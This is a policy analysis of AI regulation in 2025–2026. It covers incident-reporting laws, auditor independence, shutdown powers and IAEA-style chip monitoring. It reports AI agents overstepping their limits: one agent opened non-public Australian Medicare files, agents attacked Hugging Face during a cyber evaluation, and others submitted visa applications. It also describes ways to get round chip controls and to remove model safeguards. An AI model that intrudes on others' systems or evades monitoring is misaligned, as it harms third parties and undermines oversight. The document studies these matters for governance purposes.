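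The strongest argument for using compute as the trigger is that a developer cannot lower the figure by testing badly. A rule based on abilities alone would reward companies for not testing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. A government can avoid this by using compute or spending to decide which developers must test, then using the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. The first step is close to Ansari's view that training thresholds are useful as a first screen.

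Developers will still try to influence the tests, and evaluators will miss some dangers. When the evidence is unclear, a regulator can do what OpenAI did in February and August and apply the stricter safeguards until the developer can rule out the danger. This will sometimes put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, but it gives developers a reason to help build better tests.

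## AI incident reports, outside audits and powers to stop a model, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators will miss some dangers. A regulator therefore needs to be told when a model does something harmful, needs someone other than the developer to check the precautions, and may need the power to stop the model. By December 2026, the EU, California and New York had passed laws that require incident reports, and Illinois had required safety audits. Congress was still debating bills on reports, audits and emergency stops.

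### What the binding rules require

The EU AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details for developers that sign it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to similar models.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same thresholds as California |
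| What counts as an incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, if it kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Largely California's list |
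| Deadline | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer learns of it |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
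| Outside audits | The code calls for outside evaluators in most cases | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 goes further on audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) identifies Illinois as the state that requires them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

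California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers, the developer has to report it only if someone is hurt, the damage exceeds $1 billion, or the model deceived the developer in a particularly worrying way. This leaves out most near misses, although near-miss reports have been some of the most useful in nuclear power and aviation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but these cover risks rather than individual incidents.

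The EU code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU's penalties are also far larger than California's. A developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million in California for failing to report the same incident.

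The Commission has been able to impose those fines since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are too new to judge by their results. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, so a fine in the first four months was unlikely. Its early requests for information may also stay private. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

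### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

None of the binding rules clearly required a report. The EU code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems the closest fit, but the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and opening files in Australia may not have caused any harm on its list. Any privacy law the agent broke was probably Australian. Opening files does not injure anyone, so California's law would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. New York's law had not taken effect.

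Two bills introduced in July 2026 use broader definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it hurts no one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or hides what it is doing from a monitoring system.

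These definitions have gaps too. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could still switch off. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A broad reading of this would exempt the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cyber evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents loose on the internet were no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing".

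Since OpenAI learned of the incident at some point in August, each deadline would have fallen within a range of dates.

| Rule | Would the incident count? | Report goes to | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Doubtful | AI Office | 6 August | 5 September |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 16 August | 15 September |
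| New York RAISE Act, if in force | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | 4 August | 3 September |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Probably | Commerce Department | 4 August | 3 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | Yes, unless it happened during testing | Department of Homeland Security | 16 August | 15 September |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information, which can only report an intrusion it has noticed. An AI incident law should therefore require the developer to warn the victim as well as its own regulator, because the victim is the one who can fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent took.

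### When the developer does not know

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns something. The FRONTIER Act has the strictest version, because its 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an engineer sees convincing evidence on 3 August, the report is due on 6 August, even if the company's investigation doesn't end until 28 August.

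But a deadline still starts only once someone sees the evidence. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for at least six weeks after 18 June, so no deadline was running during that time. A developer that keeps poor records of what its agents do would get more time than one with good records.

Requiring developers to look for incidents would fix much of this. If the law had required them to search their agents' records for unauthorised access every 30 days and report anything they found within 72 hours, the Medicare report would have been due by 21 July, seven weeks before OpenAI told the government. This assumes that the search would have found the intrusion. The reporting period could instead begin when a competent developer should have known about an incident, but a regulator would then have to prove what better monitoring would have shown.

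People outside an AI developer can sometimes report an incident before the developer does. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. This would help a company that finds unexplained activity in its server logs, if it can tell that an AI agent was responsible.

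How minor an incident should developers have to report? MeriTalk (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. It seems to have done little damage, and an agency that received a report of every odd thing an agent did would soon stop reading them. A good compromise would be to require a report whenever an agent takes unauthorised action on someone else's system, whether or not it causes harm. That would cover the visa applications, the Medicare files and the Hugging Face attack, while leaving out failures that stay inside the developer's own computers. (Theft of a model would need its own rule.)

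Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed a framework that also covers incidents without injuries. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to promptly report any material loss of control over an agent, failure of a critical safeguard or discovery of dangerous cyber capabilities.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

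The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring, each company agreed to four layers of protection. It will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from both the team and the auditor.

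Those four layers end with the company's own board, not with the government. They could still shorten the delay in a case like Medicare, because better monitoring would let the developer discover the problem sooner. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Accord itself, which says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could create antitrust risk, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

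Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", and on 4 October he set up a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, in February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. According to MeriTalk, he said that a central priority was how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond, and that the group was considering making reports compulsory. He also said that developers are responsible for what their products do, even when an agent acts independently.

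The group first met on 15 October. CNA reported that the group created three committees, including one on reporting and response led by Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief. His job includes developing ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

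Early warnings would be more useful than a report written weeks later, and a voluntary channel can start work before Congress passes a law. It also lets a company report something worrying without first deciding whether it meets a legal definition. But a company facing lawsuits, or about to sell shares, has strong reasons to say nothing. The Super Intelligence Force would need to protect companies that report, as aviation's confidential system protects pilots. That will be difficult because the head of the Federal Trade Commission runs the force's committee on law enforcement.

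### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly compliance audit for any developer of frontier models that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

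Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary. Its task is much harder. It must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely each is. For example, suppose a model should bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

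0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model passes. If the true chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such a probability closely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so an auditor who wants to please a client can choose the lower figure without telling an obvious lie. The test also lets benefits to the developer's customers offset a risk to people who never use the model.

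In both cases the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the bill contains some protections. The compliance auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not tie the fee to the result. A verification organization must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't see a draft first and ask for changes. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, and can revoke a verification organization's licence if it approved precautions that turned out to be inadequate.

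These are good rules, but they leave in place the main incentive for a verification organization to please its clients. Suppose five developers are large enough to need such an organization, and one organization works for two of them. If it loses one of these clients after a harsh report, it loses half its income from this work. A developer can therefore put pressure on the organization without tying the fee to the result, because it can hire a different one the next year.

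The Gujarat trial, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, suggests a better design. Developers could still fund the pool through a fee. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factory emissions, because few organisations have the expertise and some will have worked for the developer before. But the government could still choose between the two or three that are qualified. The FRONTIER Act's power to order repeat assessments would be more effective if the government used it on a random sample as well as after signs of trouble.

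Legal liability would give the auditor another reason to be careful, but the bill removes most of it. If a model that a licensed organization assessed causes a catastrophe, the victims could sue the organization only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The reason for this limit is that no small audit firm could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would enter the market if they had to risk bankruptcy. But when auditors have little fear of lawsuits and want to keep their clients, the public must rely heavily on the licensing authority to make sure their assessments are honest.

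The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the organizations were independent. Other plans also leave independence in question, because registering or validating auditors can exclude incompetent ones but doesn't change who pays them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

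### Three ways to stop a model

An audit or incident report may reveal a danger too urgent to leave until the developer fixes it. The two bills and Anthropic's draft would each let the government stop a model, but under different conditions.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, and only if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
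| What the government must find | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | That an incident has occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control |
| When a court can review the decision | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before the model has to stop | On a petition filed within 60 days of the order |

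The Kill Switch Act requires much less harm than the FRONTIER Act, and a loss of control counts even if it does no damage. But it lets the government act only after something has happened, while the FRONTIER Act lets it act before anyone is hurt if it expects a disaster. If a model escaped and opened some files, the government could therefore issue an order under the Kill Switch Act but not under the FRONTIER Act. Only the FRONTIER Act would allow an order against a model that had behaved perfectly but was about to help someone release a virus.

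The Kill Switch Act would also make developers keep the technical means to shut a model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without a working switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it ignored a shutdown order. The requirement would be useful even if the government never issued an order, because a developer that has never practised shutting down thousands of agents may find it difficult in an emergency. The cybersecurity agency that writes the detailed rules would also have to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

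The bill's coverage is less satisfactory. It applies to a company that operates an expensive AI system, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, this definition may exclude a model the company uses only internally, even though one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use. It would also extend an order to modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its output. Neither bill can do much about a stolen model, or one that its developer has already published for anyone to download.

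Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was urgent enough. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The developer could get a hearing within weeks, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, bring up to ten years in prison.

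The bill may change a great deal before any vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the rewrite. The original would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, overriding much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The rewrite would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Trahan had released only a summary by the end of November.

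Deciding which laws are weaker will be difficult. A state law might allow 15 days to report an incident where the federal law allows 72 hours, but cover many more incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Industry groups prefer a single national standard because a company operating in 50 states could otherwise face 50 definitions of an incident.

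Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control the House and the Senate, but Trump could veto a new version. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### How high the threshold should be

The best argument for letting the government stop a model only when it expects a disaster is the harm a mistaken shutdown would do. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some of them are doctors or run businesses, and they would lose the service without warning. A shutdown could also be dangerous if power companies or hospitals had come to depend on the model.

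A low threshold also makes political misuse easier, since an official could find a minor incident at almost any developer and use it to punish a company the president dislikes. Anthropic's draft guards against this by requiring a judge's approval first. The FRONTIER Act gives weaker protection, because a provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days before a court could review it on non-constitutional grounds. A company with revenue of $100 million a day could lose up to $4.5 billion in that time.

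Another argument for a high threshold is that it would encourage developers to report incidents candidly. If reporting any loss of control could lead to a shutdown, developers would have a strong reason to define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. The Kill Switch Act has this problem, because it lets the government issue an order based on the same incidents that developers must report.

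Critics of a high threshold can point to the incidents of 2026. Baker Botts note that none of those developers had recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The threshold concerns future harm, so the government could still have acted if it had foreseen something worse. But it would have had to persuade a judge, or defend a written finding, using evidence held mostly by the developer. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, argued that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). An agent that breaks into a company and does little damage may do far more the next time, and the government would have no power to intervene in between.

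Speed matters less to this dispute than it seems. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so a court hearing need not cause a long delay. Only better monitoring by the developer could have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because it was over before OpenAI knew about it and none of these powers could have been used in time.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the threshold depends on what the government wants to do. A 45-day shutdown of a model that brings $2 billion of benefits a month costs about $3 billion. That is hard to justify on economic grounds to prevent $1 billion of damage, even if the damage is certain, but it is worthwhile to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe if the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.3%.

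Now suppose the government only blocks the model's agents from the open internet for a week, at a cost of $20 million. To prevent $1 billion of damage, that is worthwhile if the chance is above

$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2%.

The figures are invented, and deaths do not convert neatly into dollars, but the example shows why one threshold cannot suit both orders. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions but requires a finding of imminent catastrophe for any of them. The Kill Switch Act requires the government to act in proportion to the incident, but under it even a harmless loss of control can lead to a full shutdown. A better law would let an agency impose a short, narrow restriction after an unauthorised intrusion like the one at Medicare. It would require strong evidence of a catastrophe, with quick review by a judge, before the agency could withdraw the whole model from use.

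## Monitoring AI development across borders, 2023 to 2026

A US agency with the power to restrict a model cannot use that power on a developer in another country. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Researchers have since worked out much of what its inspectors would do, but no government has set one up. Under most proposals, the inspectors would count the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models.

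### Why chips take the place of uranium

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, usually in a few very large buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few governments could therefore impose a tracking system on nearly all advanced chips.

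How many chips would worry an inspector? An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

This is a rough counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, while the measured amount of plutonium in a plant never exactly matches its records.

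In Belfield's plan, each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check that it did so properly. Only countries that passed this check could import advanced chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and accepts that the case for the plan is much weaker if algorithms improve significantly or developers learn to spread training across many sites.

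### A scheme in four steps

Suppose a country owns 100,000 advanced chips. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and enters it in an international registry, which records the chip's owner and location until the chip is destroyed. Inspectors then check a random sample. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, they would have to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if 1,000 were gone, or about 3,000 if 100 were gone.

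Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance. For example, a server in Singapore could send the chip a question that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds would mean that the chip is at most 750 km away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply wouldn't prove that the chip is far away, because a network delay could also explain it. The check would also fail if a thief extracted the key and used it to answer from somewhere other than the chip's location.

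In the second step, owners declare their large data centres, including the number of chips and the power supply. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare the electricity bill with the declared work.

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are being used for. One proposal would have the chips save a copy of the model at intervals during training and send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Later, the developer hands over some of the copies, with the data it used between them. Inspectors repeat that stretch of training and check whether it produces the next copy. A developer that had secretly trained a different model could not produce copies that match the fingerprints. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 290 chips busy for 100 days, which is affordable. But nobody has yet proved such a method secure or made it work efficiently on a frontier training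 run.

The last step is to search for undeclared data centres. With cooling, 29,000 chips might draw 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes, and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. But a data centre used for weather forecasting looks much the same, and nobody has published a false alarm rate for this kind of detection. A developer could also divide the chips between 40 ordinary warehouses that use a megawatt each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and in one run the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether developers could train the most advanced models this way.

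*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, is the most detailed assessment of what works. It rates 20 measures by their readiness. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not the judgment of a panel of engineers.

| Step | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Customs data that reveal suspicious trade routes | A chip registry, and location checks by timing | Location checks built into hardware that resists tampering |
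| Declare data centres | Inspections, electricity meters and cloud companies' billing records | Identity checks on cloud customers | Counters inside chips that record every operation |
| Check a declared run | Software that recognises AI training, if the data centre cooperates | The same software against someone disguising the work | Fingerprints of the model, and secure records from a whole cluster of chips |
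| Find undeclared sites | Rough detection from power use | Telling AI from other heavy computing | |

The recognition software has identified AI training correctly 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Nvidia's H100 has security features that can be used to verify work done on a single chip. As of April 2026, these features still did not cover jobs that use many chips together, which include every frontier training run.

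Ansari finds that the measures a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar features, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments could impose such features while chipmaking remains concentrated, which Ansari expects to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Those dates are largely guesswork, but every chip sold in the meantime will lack a counter.

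Inspectors would also have to deal with physical tampering, because a government with the right laboratory equipment can cut open a chip it owns and alter its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, so Ansari argues that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. The greater danger is that a government might plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

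### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be copied, because it is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. The developer would still have its copy, and a chip registry would not show the theft because no chips would have moved.

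The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens, enough for several novels, would take

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about one 47-millionth of the training compute. A single server with eight H100s can run the model. However, a government that wanted to run a million copies as hackers would still need a great many chips. Controls on hardware can therefore limit the scale of misuse even when they cannot prevent it.

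Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model without having to steal it. The best of these models trail the frontier by only a few months. If the lag is six months and inspectors stop a government from training a dangerous model in January, it may be able to download a similar one in July. Developers cannot recall a published model. Ansari adds in *Beyond Training* that further training can remove the model's built-in safeguards, and that someone who runs it on their own computer avoids any checks by a cloud company.

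Monitoring chips would therefore only delay access to dangerous abilities, leaving time to prepare for them. A treaty could also ban the publication of the most capable models, but every country with a leading developer would have to join. The United States left publication unrestricted when it first wrote export controls for models. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains, a rule of January 2025 required a licence to export closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations but did not cover published models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

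Trade secrets are a worse problem in AI inspections than at a nuclear plant, where inspectors can often take their measurements without seeing a secret process. To repeat part of a training run, AI inspectors need the model, the data and the training method, the things a rival would most like to steal. One proposed solution is to run the check on a neutral group of computers that both countries trust, with software that sends out only the result. Both countries would have to examine the machines closely enough to be sure that neither had planted a way to copy the data.

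Some of the hardware proposals go further than the IAEA's powers, which do not include switching off a reactor. In one, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Few countries would build an economy on chips that Washington could disable. The threat would be smaller if a majority of several governments had to agree before anyone could withhold a licence, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

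### The defence of an imperfect analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Critics mention the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of an event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger.

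Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear method would not work for AI. For example, the difficulty of tracking software has led several researchers to concentrate on chips. Nuclear history also supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which one proposal adapts into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In this version, rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the data centres it depends on. Governments also seriously discussed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants in 1946, which makes similar ideas for AI seem less outlandish.

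This defence is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to discredit, because its successes and failures both count in its favour. Hatz also left out papers that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so people who reject it outright are probably underrepresented. A stricter test is whether nuclear history has improved the design of an AI proposal. The focus on chips passes, although the limits of chip tracking are now becoming clear in practice.

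### Export controls as a test of chip tracking

The US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, are the best evidence of how chip tracking works when some buyers have a reason to hide where the chips go.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Nobody outside the government could see how many chips it had approved until 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's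 military, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. At the rate used above, the 879,000 chips would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Hardly any of those chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. A list of licences is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a country has, because it omits smuggled chips and includes chips that were never shipped. It also doesn't show where each chip is now, which an inspector needs to know.

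Detection can take a long time, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows. Trade records reviewed by Bloomberg suggest that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If we assume each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be 115,000 chips, about four times as many as the training run above needs.

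US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then, US officials also suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless.

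Even then, the department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. A chip registry with location checks could have settled much of the question within days. But the obstacles were also institutional. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that Commerce agents lost the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating. The Commerce Department also approves chip sales that the president supports, a conflict of interest much like the one Congress removed in 1974 when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

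### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet instead of smuggling them into China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The limit also applies to companies whose parent is based in one of those countries.

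That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is strict, since 750 chips would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company, its operator needs permission, and operators already renting to one have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

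A customer could still get the 29,000 chips it needs by renting 700 from each of 42 data centres. The rule adds together linked data centres that share work, but each operator sees only its own part of the job. If the customer rents through a different shell company each time, the link may go unnoticed unless operators compare records. Money launderers similarly split bank deposits to keep each one just below the amount a bank must report.

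Governments and companies are introducing some parts of a monitoring system without a treaty. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and the US Congress is considering adding new chip controls to the yearly defence bill. These measures will catch some smuggling, but they serve the United States and its suppliers, while a treaty would need records that China also trusted.

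### What Washington and Beijing would have to reveal

American policy currently conflicts with the bargain behind an "IAEA for AI". The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections, and Belfield would offer chips on the same terms. The United States withholds its best chips from China to stay ahead. If China gets no chips in return, it has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres. The United States, for its part, has little reason to sell the chips if it thinks it can win without an agreement.

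After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. But the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

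The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the rule on rented chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety rules. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither country could easily check whether the other kept such a promise, because a weapon looks the same whether or not its software requires a person's approval.

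An agreement on chips would be easier to check, but each side would have to disclose sensitive information. The United States would have to declare its largest data centres, including any that do secret military work. China would have to say how many advanced chips it has. That would expose smugglers and the middlemen who supplied them, so its first declaration would probably need an amnesty. China would also have to report the chips its own factories make, since a registry based on TSMC's output would miss them.

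Both governments might worry that a list of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran has refused to give the IAEA an updated account of its uranium, and "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" depends on the threat of attacking data centres. Inspections would be much easier to accept if the two sides first agreed not to attack declared sites, though neither could be certain the other would keep its promise.

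One study in Hatz's review argues that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had rejected the earlier Baruch Plan when it seemed likely to preserve an American lead. If the study is right, the United States and China will accept serious inspections only when neither expects to win the AI race outright, or both fear a danger that could come from either country, such as an AI system that escapes control.

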